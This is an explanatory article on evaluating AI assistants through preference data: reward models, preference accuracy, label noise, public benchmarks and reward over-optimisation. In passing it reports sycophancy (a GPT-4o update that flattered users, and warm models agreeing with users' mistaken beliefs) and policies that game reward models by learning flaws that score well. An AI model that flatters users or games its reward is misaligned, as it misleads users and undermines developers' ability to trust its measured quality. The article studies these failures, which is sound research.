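# Evaluating AI assistants against majority user preference: preference accuracy, win rates and online A/B tests

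## Preferences, reward models and the stages of evaluation

An AI assistant is a language model that a developer has trained to answer requests in conversation. The model first learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. At that point it tends to continue a question instead of answering it, so developers train it further, first on examples of good answers and then on people's judgments of its own answers. This last step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, a model OpenAI trained in 2022. Developers have since added training on tasks that a program can grade, such as mathematics. Programs can't grade tact or tone in the same way, so developers still rely on people's preferences for those qualities.

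Developers also use preference to decide whether a new assistant is an improvement. They check how often a model predicts people's choices between pairs of answers, how often a new assistant's answers beat an older one's, and how users behave when a random share of them receive the new version.

Suppose a team runs an assistant that handles 10 million conversations a day and must decide whether to replace the current version with a warmer one. Lambert illustrates the difference with two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. The blunt assistant tells the user that they will be fine and should practise a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. The warmer assistant gives much the same advice, but it first acknowledges that this sounds stressful, then suggests a single run-through, one or two points to get across, and rest.

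OpenAI has faced this decision more than once. It made GPT-5 less formal after users complained that it felt cold, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. OpenAI later described GPT-5.1 Instant as "warmer by default". The decision matters partly because hundreds of millions of people use the company's default model, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026).

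### Collecting a preference pair

To collect a preference pair, developers have the assistant write two responses to a prompt, show both to a person and record which one the person prefers. The person may be a paid annotator with written instructions or an ordinary user whose app displays two replies side by side. Many interfaces also ask how much better the preferred response is. A common scale has five points, running from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and some early work used eight points to rule out ties. Lambert notes that developers usually keep only the binary label for training.

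The responses should come from the team's own recent models. Language models phrase things differently, so labels on another company's outputs are less useful for choosing between this assistant's responses. But new comparisons are expensive. In Lambert's example, a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, and the labels arrive over roughly six weeks.

A label records a relative judgment, so the chosen response can still be wrong if the other one was worse. Annotators also work under instructions and time pressure, and they may reward a confident answer even when it is false, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The instructions can change what "prefer" means. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions of a model. Annotators ranked replies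 by how engaging they were, rather than how accurate or useful they were. The team also filtered the pairs by differences in length and number of emojis, because a model trained on the raw pairs might have learned to reward long replies and little else.

### Fitting a reward model

The training that follows requires a judgment on every response the assistant tries out, which is far more judgments than people could supply. The team therefore trains a reward model, a second language model modified to read a prompt and a response and output a single number that should reflect how much people would like the response.

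Annotators never supplied such numbers, only choices, so the team needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives the warm reply to the panicking speaker a score of 2.0 and the blunt reply 1.2. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%, of people would choose the warm reply. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give about 95%.

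Training works in the opposite direction, from people's choices to scores. For each preference pair, the training procedure computes the probability that the reward model assigned to the choice the person made. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. With the scores above, it is 0.37 if the person chose the warm reply and 1.17 if they chose the blunt one. The procedure adjusts the reward model to reduce the average penalty over the whole dataset. If 69 of 100 people had chosen the warm reply, the total penalty would be lowest when the warm reply scored ln(69/31), or 0.8, higher than the blunt one.

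A team can misread the scores if it forgets that the formula uses only the difference between them. Scores of 102.0 and 101.2 would yield the same 69 per cent as scores of 2.0 and 1.2, so a score of 2.0 does not by itself mean that a response is good. Two responses can be 0.8 apart whether both are terrible or both are excellent.

The size of a difference is also easy to misread as the strength of people's feelings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that a larger difference makes the preference "more reliable". If everyone picks the version of an answer without a typing error, the difference will be very large, although hardly anyone minds the error much. The same 69 per cent could come from a hundred people who all waver and lean slightly toward warmth, or from 69 who always want it and 31 who never do, and the formula fits both populations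 equally well.

### Training the policy, and majority taste

The policy is the assistant model that writes the responses. To train it, developers give it prompts, have it write several responses to each, score them with the reward model, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Repeating this many times moves the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model is only an approximation, developers normally subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy moves further from its starting version.

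*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal solution to this trade-off. The trained policy produces each response with a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(β × score). The developer sets β, and a larger value makes training favour high scores more strongly. Suppose the starting policy writes only the warm and the blunt reply, each half the time. With the scores above and β = 1, the trained policy writes the warm reply 69 per cent of the time, matching the share of people who chose it. With β = 5, it does so 98 per cent of the time. Real training only approximates this solution, but a larger β still favours the higher-scoring reply more strongly, so a moderate lean among annotators can turn into near-uniform behaviour in the product.

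Pooled comparisons pull the assistant toward majority taste, meaning what most people choose in the moment. People whose taste differs from that of most annotators get the same policy as everyone else. Halpern and colleagues trace this to the standard method's assumption that annotators are interchangeable and that their disagreements are noise around one shared opinion.

"Majority" is slightly loose, however. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by the chance that a random person prefers each one to a randomly drawn alternative. This is the Borda rule from voting theory, which favours widely acceptable responses and can give a different result from a majority vote. Suppose a jokey reply is added to the warm and blunt ones, and 51 of 100 people rank them blunt, warm, jokey, while the other 49 rank them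 warm, jokey, blunt. The blunt reply beats each of the others by 51 to 49. But Bradley-Terry fitting ranks the warm reply first, because it gets 49 votes against blunt and all 100 against jokey, an average of 74.5, while the blunt reply averages 51.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the reward model, which in effect ranks responses by the number of head-to-head contests they win. In this example, the blunt reply then ranks first. The people and their opinions are the same in both cases, so which reply the assistant learns to give depends on a data preparation step that few would think of as a decision about values.

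### Four things a developer might want to know

A preference pair is direct evidence of what people choose now. A developer deciding on the warmer candidate probably also wants to know how strongly people care, whether they are better off later, and whether anyone is seriously harmed.

The team loses the strength of each preference early, when it reduces the rating scale to a binary label. Someone who slightly prefers a friendly opening sentence to none contributes one label, and so does someone who urgently needs a plain answer about a drug interaction and finds it buried under sympathy.

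Later benefit is missing for a simpler reason: the label is collected too soon. The panicking speaker can say tonight which reply feels better, but won't find out until tomorrow which advice worked, and by then nobody is collecting labels. Signals from live use also cover only a short time. For example, one signal that Nie and colleagues tried at Meta was whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes of a reply.

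Preference comparisons can miss serious harm, mostly because the samples are too small. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would occur about 100 times a day at the team's scale, but a set of 5,000 comparisons drawn from the same traffic would most likely contain no case of it.

A change that improves the first of the four can worsen the others, and an experiment suggests that making a model warmer may do this. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the assistant's side of 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, keeping the content the same, and trained five language models on the result. They tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The warm versions' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'.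 The gap was 11 points when the user's message contained a mistaken belief, and 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion. Scores on standard benchmarks of broad knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model scored lower on broad knowledge.

Ibrahim and colleagues also retrained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. Their error rates were close to the originals' or lower, so retraining alone does not explain the increase in errors after warmth training. The size of the effect may not carry over to other systems, because the models date from 2024 and the losses were smaller and less consistent when the researchers asked for warmth through written instructions instead of training. The team therefore cannot use these figures to estimate its own candidate's error rate. It still has a reason to measure errors separately from preference, since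 a user who holds a mistaken belief is poorly placed to mark down an assistant that agrees with it.

### The order of work

Teams usually evaluate a candidate in stages, starting with those that are cheap and expose no users to it.

| Stage | The question it answers |
|---|---|
| Preference accuracy | On preference pairs that the team kept out of training, how often does the reward model give the higher score to the response the person chose? |
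| Win rate | On the same prompts, how often does a judge prefer the candidate's response to the baseline's? |
| Expert and safety checks | Do experienced testers, or tests aimed at known dangers, find behaviour that ought to stop a release? |
| Small A/B test | When a small random share of live users gets the candidate, do they behave differently from users who keep the current version? |
| Release | Do the results, taken together, justify giving the candidate to everyone? |
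| Monitoring | Does the candidate do anything at full scale that the earlier stages missed? |

The baseline is the version a candidate has to beat, which here is the assistant the team already runs. The judge decides each comparison and can be a user, a paid annotator, a reward model or another language model. Offline evaluation is measurement on stored or written prompts, and it includes the first two stages and most safety tests.

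The sequence is close to what large developers report. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists offline evaluations, hands-on testing by staff, safety evaluations that can block a launch, and then an A/B test with a small number of users. A week before publishing this list, OpenAI had released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and none of these stages had stopped it. Nie and colleagues computed win rates against the previous version, put each model through automated safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and ran seven-day A/B tests, typically with 10 per cent of traffic on the new model and 10 per cent on the old.

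Preference accuracy evaluates the reward model, while every later stage evaluates the policy trained on that model's scores. A reward model with high preference accuracy can still produce a disappointing assistant, because training leads the policy to write responses unlike any in the stored pairs.

Meta also used the released model to collect data for the next round. It filtered the model's conversations with users for privacy and safety, then sent them to annotators for new comparisons, which trained the next reward model. If the team with 10 million conversations a day works the same way and releases the warmer candidate, its annotators will mostly be comparing warm replies next month.

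## Measuring preference accuracy on held-out comparisons

Before training a warmer candidate against a reward model, the team needs to check whether the reward model can predict choices outside its training data. The usual measure is preference accuracy on held-out pairs, where random guessing scores 50%. The calculation is simple, but the result depends heavily on who labeled the pairs and how old the labels are.

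### Building the test set

The team first samples prompts from the traffic it wants to make predictions about. At 10 million conversations a day, prompts are plentiful, but many are nearly identical. Nie and colleagues, who built Meta's chat characters, removed near-duplicate prompts and then adjusted the mix. For example, they required at least 10% of the samples to come from the first turn of a conversation and no more than 3% to come from any single character. Some adjustment is necessary because removing near-duplicates makes common requests rarer in the test than in the product.

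Annotators then choose between two responses to each prompt, and the team sets some of the pairs aside for testing. It should split the data by conversation, or better still by user. Two pairs from one conversation share most of their text, so if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the reward model can score well on the test partly by memorizing the shared text.

If the reward model picks the chosen response on a share p of n pairs, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 70% accuracy on 2,000 pairs, that is √(0.7 × 0.3/2,000), or about 1 percentage point, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 68% to 72%. The formula assumes the pairs are independent. If the 2,000 pairs come from 400 long chats, the real uncertainty is probably larger, because a reward model that gets a user's preference wrong on one pair will tend to get it wrong on others from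 the same chat.

To compare two reward models, the team should run both on the same pairs. On most pairs, both models will score the same response higher, so those pairs don't affect the difference in accuracy. If the models disagree on 15% of the 2,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points. It would be about 1.4 points if each model had a separate test set of the same size.

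### The effect of label noise

The error bar accounts only for which pairs happened to land in the test. A larger problem is that the "right answer" to each pair is usually one person's choice. If 69 of 100 people would choose the warm reply to the panicking speaker, there is a 31% chance that the test records the blunt reply as the right answer. Even a reward model that always predicts the majority's choice would then be marked wrong on that pair.

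Call the response that most people would choose the majority label. Let q be the probability that a single annotator picks it, and a the probability that the reward model does. The reward model gets credit if both pick the majority response. It also gets credit if both miss it, since with only two responses they must then have picked the same one. If their misses are independent,

measured accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

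Suppose q is 0.75. A reward model with a = 0.80 has a measured accuracy of 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25, or 65%. Improving a to 0.90 halves the model's errors but raises its measured accuracy only to 70%. A perfect reward model scores 75%.

The formula rearranges to (1 − q) + a(2q − 1), so each one-point gain in true accuracy raises measured accuracy by 2q − 1 points, or half a point when q is 0.75. A team that knows q is 0.75 can convert a measured accuracy of 70% to a true accuracy of 90%. The conversion also doubles the error bar, from 1 point to 2, and the team would need four times as many pairs to bring it back to 1.

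Independence is a doubtful assumption, because the pairs that divide people are often the ones that reward models get wrong. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with 95% of annotators choosing the majority response, and half are contested, with only 55% choosing it. The average q is still 0.75. A reward model that matches the majority on 98% of the easy pairs and 62% of the contested ones has a true accuracy of 80%, but its measured accuracy is 72%, not the 65% given by the simple formula. If the team then raises its accuracy on the contested pairs from 62% to 82%, its true accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, as before, but its measured accuracy rises by only one point, to 73%. On a test of 2,000 pairs, the team could easily mistake that gain for chance.

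### How often people agree

The team can estimate q by giving the same pairs to several annotators. Two annotators agree when both pick the majority response or both pick the other one, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². At q = 0.75, they agree only 62.5% of the time.

Published agreement rates vary considerably by task. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on long research reports, annotators agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussing their differences. If 63% is the rate at which two annotators made the same choice, q was about 0.755. The 85% figure can't be converted the same way because the annotators' choices were no longer independent after they talked. Discussion can correct an oversight, but it can also lead someone to abandon a choice they had good reason to make.

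Public datasets with repeated labels show a similar amount of disagreement. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) analyzes MultiPref, in which several people judged each pair of responses. On 45.6% of the examples, at least one person preferred each response. People agreed more when asked which response was less harmful, with fully consistent judgments on 87.1% of examples. In a second dataset, HelpSteer2, people rated single responses from 0 to 4. The helpfulness ratings spread over at least two points for 43.5% of the responses, and 24.3% of the responses received both low and high ratings. That looks more like people wanting different things than like people sharing an opinion and labeling carelessly.

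Researchers have also tried to estimate noise by flagging labels that look wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates noise rates of 3.6% for the original HelpSteer, 39% for HH-RLHF (human comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022) and 48% for SHP (preferences derived from Reddit votes). These estimates depend on what the flagging method counts as a mistake, and a rate of 48% would make SHP's labels barely better than coin flips, so the estimates shouldn't be read as one minus q for a typical annotator.

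Human agreement is a useful comparison for automated judges but not a strict limit, although some researchers use it as a ceiling. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) does so for a judge of generated images, with the majority vote of five annotators as the reference. At q = 0.75, two annotators agree with each other 62.5% of the time, while a perfect reward model agrees with one annotator 75% of the time and with the majority of five about 90% of the time. A reward model that scores 70% against single labels therefore exceeds the human agreement rate, but only because it averages over more people's judgments.

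### Two accuracy studies at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie et al., March 2026) contains unusually detailed accuracy figures from a live product. The team built its models from Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight language model, and deployed new versions between July 2024 and April 2025. q may be lower here than for questions with a correct answer, because the annotators judged how engaging replies were.

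The first study tested the effect of disagreement directly. Three annotators judged each pair in a set taken from user traffic. Nie and colleagues then trained reward models on different versions of these labels and tested the models both on pairs using the label of one annotator chosen at random and on pairs where all three had agreed.

Training appeared to barely improve accuracy on the randomly chosen labels. A pointwise model, which scores each response separately, was 59.0% accurate before this training and at most 60.2% accurate after it. On a test of 2,000 pairs, a gain of 1.2 points would be about one standard error. On the unanimous pairs, pointwise accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%. The accuracy of a pairwise model, which reads both responses together, rose from 59.1% to at most 61.5% on the random labels, and from 67.1% to as much as 72.9% on the unanimous pairs.

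The baseline's accuracy rose from 59% to 67% even though the model was the same in both tests. Unanimous pairs have cleaner labels, but they are also easier. A company that reports 71% on unanimous pairs may therefore have a reward model no better than that of a company that reports 60% on single labels.

Nie and colleagues conclude that tests with one label per pair are too noisy to tell trained models from the baseline. That is right for a test of ordinary size, but more pairs can make up for noisy labels. At a uniform q of 0.75, three annotators agree unanimously on 44% of pairs, and their shared choice is the majority response 96% of the time. Obtaining 2,000 unanimous pairs would therefore take about 13,700 labels. With one label on each of 13,700 different pairs instead, an improvement from a = 0.80 to a = 0.90 would appear as a rise of 5 points with a standard error of 0.4. On the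 unanimous pairs, the rise would be about 9 points with a standard error of about 0.9. The larger set of single labels detects the improvement at least as well, although its accuracy figure will be lower and readers need to know q to interpret it.

Label noise had much less effect in training. The pointwise model scored 70.96% on the unanimous test when trained on one random label per pair, and 70.86% when trained only on unanimous pairs. This makes sense if most labels are correct, because noise then shrinks the gap between the two responses' scores without reversing their order. Nie and colleagues caution that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement than tasks measuring engagement.

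The second study looked at how quickly a reward model goes out of date. The team added labels in batches from September to December 2024, trained a new pointwise model after each batch, and tested every model on every batch. Some labels came from static chats, in which annotators read a finished conversation and judged the last reply. Others came from interactive chats, in which they talked to the character and judged two replies at each turn.

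| Newest data in training | Static, newest batch | Static, later batches | Interactive, newest batch | Interactive, later batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 55.8–57.5% | 60.8% | 50.0–51.3% |
| 18 October | 72.1% | 55.5–55.7% | 64.4% | 51.0–52.1% |
| 18 November | 72.5% | 61.9% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | none | 66.9% | none |

A reward model that scored over 72% on its newest static batch fell to between 55% and 62% on batches collected afterwards, and was close to guessing on later interactive chats. The September model scored 50.0% on the November interactive batch, while the November model scored 62.8%. If the team tested on pairs it had kept out of training, noisy labels can't fully explain the September model's score, because the labels contained something to learn. Nie and colleagues attribute the weak results on interactive data to a greater shift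 in the data or a harder task. They kept the annotation guidelines largely constant, so changed instructions are an unlikely cause, though the prompts and replies could have changed.

Training the reward models on new batches did not reduce their accuracy on old ones. The December model scored 74.2% on the September static batch, slightly higher than the September model did.

The team with 10 million conversations a day should therefore hold out comparisons by date as well as by user. If it mixes three months of labels and tests on a random tenth, it will measure how well the reward model predicts choices from those three months. But it will use the reward model on future replies, from a warmer assistant than any in the data. Training on the first two months and testing on the third gives a lower accuracy, which is probably closer to the model's accuracy on those future replies.

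### Public tests

Public benchmarks let a team compare its reward model with other people's. *RewardBench*, which the non-profit research institute Ai2 released in 2024, was an early one. Each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected response, and a reward model gets the comparison right if it scores the chosen response higher. The designers looked for pairs with a subtle but checkable reason to prefer one response, such as a bug or a false statement in the other.

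Once leading reward models did well on this test, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made a harder one, *RewardBench 2*. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions that real users had put to chatbots. In most of the test, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. A reward model that scores the correct response above any given wrong one 90% of the time would pick the correct response only 73% of the time if the three comparisons were independent. They aren't, since all three involve the same correct response.

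There are six domains, and each has its own way of deciding what is correct:

- **Factuality:** two language models judge each response separately, and the designers keep the label only if they agree.
- **Precise instructions:** a program checks whether a response obeys a constraint such as avoiding the letter "u".
- **Maths:** the designers took the most common answer among several responses, then checked every item by hand.
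- **Safety:** written criteria say whether the assistant should comply or refuse, and people verified the examples.
- **Focus:** the wrong responses answer a slightly altered version of the prompt, so they drift off the point.
- **Ties:** several answers are equally good, as with "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without large gaps between the correct ones.

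The final score is the plain average of the six. The 102 prompts in Ties therefore count as much as the 495 in Focus.

The top score in the original paper was 84.1, for an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork. It scored 98.4 on focus and 96.7 on safety, but 77.6 on maths and 66.3 on precise instructions. The best scores have changed little since then. In June 2026, *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reported 85.0 for Qwen3.5-27B, a general language model, when it was given a written evaluation procedure and checking tools, and 81.1 without them. Adding evidence specific to each question, such as reference answers, raised the score to 86.0, but most entrants don't get that help. In September, *PoEM* (2026) still gave 84.1 for the Skywork model.

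A lead of 0.9 points over Skywork is within sampling error. If Ties behaves roughly like the other domains, the standard error of Skywork's average is about 1.1 points, and most of that comes from the three smallest domains. Chen and colleagues also list GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 65, but those models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how well today's flagship models would judge.

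Scores from different papers may not come from the same test, so it's safest to compare reward models within a single table. *VERA* (2026) replaces the official scoring of the Ties subset with a simple choice of the best answer, and warns that averages that include this score aren't comparable with published ones. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves Ties out, which reduces the set to 1,763 cases, and then uses 500 of those for development. *RM-OPD* (2026) uses only the 633 maths and safety prompts.

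An average can also hide a weakness that should rule a reward model out. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that its judge, which writes its own marking criteria, scores 81.9 on precise instructions against Skywork's 64.1, but 72.4 on safety against Skywork's 96.7. The results in VERA are more worrying for a team that trains on popular choice. The researchers adapted a judge using general-purpose judgments and votes from Arena, a site where visitors choose between anonymous chatbots. The smaller version improved in the other five domains, but its safety accuracy fell from 81.4% to 50.4%. The researchers needed additional safety labels to recover some of the loss.

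RM-Bench, another public test, checks whether a reward model mistakes polish for quality. It uses 1,327 prompts and varies the style of both the correct and the incorrect response. In its hard pairs, the incorrect response is better presented. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that a version of the Skywork model trained on 40 million pairs averages 96.0, so top models have little room to improve on this test. The researchers' own reward model, built on Google's Gemma 2 9B, scored 87.6 on the easy pairs and 42.4 on the hard ones. The hard score is worse than guessing, which the model's average of 66.9 doesn't show. After the researchers changed its training to reduce the bias toward polish, the hard score rose to 52.6 and the easy score fell to 82.0.

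RewardBench 2 tests correctness, which Malik and colleagues chose deliberately because human preferences are subjective. Even a perfect score would therefore leave the team's main question open. Other tests, including the human-preference part of the PPE benchmark, measure agreement with people. Diffusion Reward Models reports both kinds of score for the same reward models. QRM-Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B tie at 76.7 on RewardBench 2, but the first agrees with human preferences 52.3% of the time and the second 64.2%. The best of the 20 or so models in the comparison agrees 70.6% of the time. If one voter matches the majority three times in four, the simple noise formula converts 70.6% into a true accuracy of about 91%, which would leave less room for improvement than the raw figure suggests.

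The team can use RewardBench 2 to check whether its reward model will reward false or unsafe answers, but it needs its own recent comparisons to find out whether users will like the warm reply. It can't tell from either result how good an assistant trained with the reward model will be.

### Dropping or keeping contested pairs

Because disagreement makes accuracy hard to interpret, many teams drop the pairs that annotators disagree about. DeepResearch RewardBench excludes a pair if annotators can't reach a consensus through discussion, on the grounds that each response may have its own advantages. This makes sense for testing whether a reward model can spot a clear error, but less sense for testing taste.

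Suppose the team keeps only pairs on which three annotators agree. If 98 of 100 people prefer a reply without a typing error, the team will keep that pair 94% of the time. It will keep the warm and blunt replies to the panicking speaker, which divide people 69 to 31, only 36% of the time. The filtered test then contains too many typing errors and loses most of the comparisons that the release decision depends on. When the team does keep a warm-or-blunt pair, the label favours the warm reply 92% of the time, so anyone reading the filtered data would think that hardly anybody wanted the blunt one.

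Dropping difficult pairs also raises measured accuracy without improving the model. In one experiment in *Diffusion Reward Models*, a reward model skipped the 30% of helpfulness comparisons on which it was least confident. Its accuracy was 88.1% on the rest, compared with 80.8% on the full set. Dropping pairs that annotators were unsure about would probably have a similar effect.

The alternative is to keep contested pairs and record how contested they are. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes experiments that turn several annotations of a pair into a share, such as 0.69 for the warm reply, and train on the share instead of the winner. A test can use the same shares. Suppose one reward model gives the warm reply a 69% chance and another gives it 95%. Both get the same preference accuracy, because both put the warm reply first. But the negative-logarithm penalty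 used in training, averaged over the 100 people, is 0.62 for the first model and 0.96 for the second. The overconfident model would push the assistant harder toward warmth than people's choices justify.

Teams can also record how strongly annotators prefer the response they choose. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models trained on these graded labels were better calibrated and made fewer strong predictions about subtle differences. But grading adds another source of noise, because an annotator can pick the right response and still exaggerate how much better it is.

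A practical compromise is to collect one label for most test pairs and about five for a random subset, then report accuracy separately for pairs with strong and weak agreement. This costs much less than labelling every pair several times, and the subset also provides an estimate of q. The subset can't distinguish carelessness from settled differences in taste, so the team could also show the same annotators the same pairs a few weeks later. If their choices change at random, the disagreement was mostly noise, and more labels will average it out. If the same 31 people choose the blunt reply again, more labels won't help, and a single score for everyone will still mispredict their choices.

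## Checking whether an accurate reward model trains a better assistant

Preference accuracy counts every wrong prediction equally, but some errors affect training more than others because training makes the highest-scoring responses more common. If the reward model overrates responses with a particular flaw, the assistant will tend to learn that flaw and repeat it, even if few of the test pairs contained it.

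Suppose that 5% of the assistant's replies to nervous speakers promise something it can't know, such as that the audience will love the talk, and that the reward model gives these replies its top score. Before training the assistant, the team has it write 16 replies to each prompt and shows the user the one with the highest score (best-of-N selection, with N = 16). The chance that none of the 16 contains such a promise is 0.95^16, or 44%, so nervous speakers get one 56% of the time. With 64 replies, they would get one 96% of the time.

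An accuracy test would show little sign of this. If the team draws two replies at random, exactly one contains the promise 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). Even if annotators reject the promise every time, the flaw lowers the reward model's accuracy by only 9.5 points. A different reward model could lose the same 9.5 points on pairs of nearly equal replies, where it hardly matters which one wins. Best-of-16 selection would work well with this second model but not with the first, even though their accuracy is the same.

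Reinforcement learning can shift replies further toward high scores than best-of-16 does. In the ideal solution described earlier, training multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(β × score). If the promise adds 3 points to a reply's score, the share of replies containing it rises from 5% to 51% when β is 1, and to more than 95% when β is 2. A promise that starts in one reply in 200 would lower accuracy by about one point, but with β = 2 it would appear in 67% of replies after training.

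### When the score rises and quality falls

Reward over-optimisation occurs when the policy's score under the reward model keeps rising while the quality of its responses falls. It is hard to measure with human judges because they would have to judge the policy again at every stage of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of people. This model supplied all the preference labels and could then score the policy as often as needed. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose at first and later fell.

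Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern with these methods, using GPT-4 to judge quality. The pattern remained after they corrected for response length.

Researchers usually measure how far a policy has moved from its starting point with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero for the starting policy and grows as the new policy favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces. Choosing the best of N responses corresponds to a divergence of ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for 16 responses and about 8 for 8,192.

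How much divergence a team can afford depends on how much preference data it has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the divergence the team allows. Their argument treats the quality of responses as independent draws from a bell curve. With about 5,000 comparisons, a team can compare every pair among 100 responses and so pick out the best, which will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. To do the same with 200 responses it needs about 20,000 comparisons, and the best of 200 is only about 2.7 standard deviations above average. More optimisation can't make up for missing data, because beyond some point the reward model no longer knows which responses are better.

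To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They used each small model to choose among N responses, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest true score it reached at any N. The formula fitted well. It implies that doubling the comparisons from 150,000 to 300,000 provides only about a tenth of the total gain between 600 and 300,000. The pattern held when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly worse.

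The exact form of the curve is less certain, since plain log M fits the smallest reward model about equally well. The experiment also used no human labels and did not train the policy. The practical implication is still that a team that quadruples its labels should allow only slightly more optimisation, and a team with few labels should stop early.

### Two reward models with the same accuracy

Two reward models with nearly equal test scores can produce very different assistants. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. A generative reward model is a language model that reads two responses, writes out a comparison and then names the better one. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B scored 74.7% and 74.1%, respectively, on HelpSteer3, 88.5% and 87.9% on a version of RewardBench 2 split into pairs, and 65.1% and 65.2% on the human-preference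 part of PPE.

The researchers then used each reward model to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with the same prompts and settings. Another model had written a reference response to every prompt. The policy received +1 if the reward model preferred its response to the reference and −1 if not. It also received −1 if its response was much longer than the reference, so that it couldn't get +1 by padding its response.

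The reward rose steadily in both runs. Lai and colleagues also tested the policy at intervals on mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and conversation. With Qwen3-14B as the reward model, the policy's average score rose from 53.9 before training to 59.1 at the end. With RRM-32B, the average collapsed, which a developer watching only the reward would have missed.

Lai and colleagues think the difference lies in why each reward model picks the right response. In their example, which resembles the team's own, a user says that they froze during a presentation. One reply is sympathetic and gives its advice in bullet points, while the other gives a clinical account of anxiety. A reward model that prefers the sympathetic reply because of its bullet points ranks the pair correctly, but a policy trained with it may learn to write bullet points.

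To measure this, the researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Pro compare each reward model's stated reasons with a reference explanation. They call a correct choice with the wrong reasons "spurious correctness". On HelpSteer3, it accounted for 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. On PPE, the figures were 62.4% and 36.9%.

Training a reward model on labels alone can make this worse. When the researchers trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but spurious correctness rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. They then trained another copy that earned a reward only if both its choice and its reasons were right. Policies trained with the original model averaged 59.1, compared with 59.4 for the label-trained copy and 61.7 for the copy trained on both.

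The gap between the reward model's accuracy and the policy's performance is clearer with the smaller Qwen3-8B. Label training raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the policy trained with it averaged 57.6, compared with 58.1 for the policy trained with the original model. That half-point drop could be chance, but the 6.5-point gain in accuracy evidently did not improve the policy.

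Across the reward models in the study, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the resulting policy, depending on the test. The share of pairs on which both the reward model's choice and its reasons were right correlated with policy quality at 0.92 to 0.96. These higher figures are probably inflated. They come from a handful of reward models, some of which the researchers had trained to do well on this measure, and with so few data points, one collapsed policy can greatly change a correlation.

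The measure also depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and then judged whether other explanations matched them. For HelpSteer3, it wrote the references by combining human reviews. Lai and colleagues compared its judgments with people's on 53 cases and found good agreement. But the reasons a language model writes may not be what led to its choice, and a reward model that outputs only a number gives no reasons to check. The result of comparing the two training runs is therefore much better supported than the proposed explanation for it.

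### Choosing responses and training on them

Accuracy predicts results better if the team uses the reward model only to select responses. Malik and colleagues had each of 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose.

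The researchers deliberately used a fairly weak model to write the responses, because stronger models gave correct answers so often that it mattered less which of the 16 responses the reward model chose. The correlation may therefore be lower for a team whose assistant is already good.

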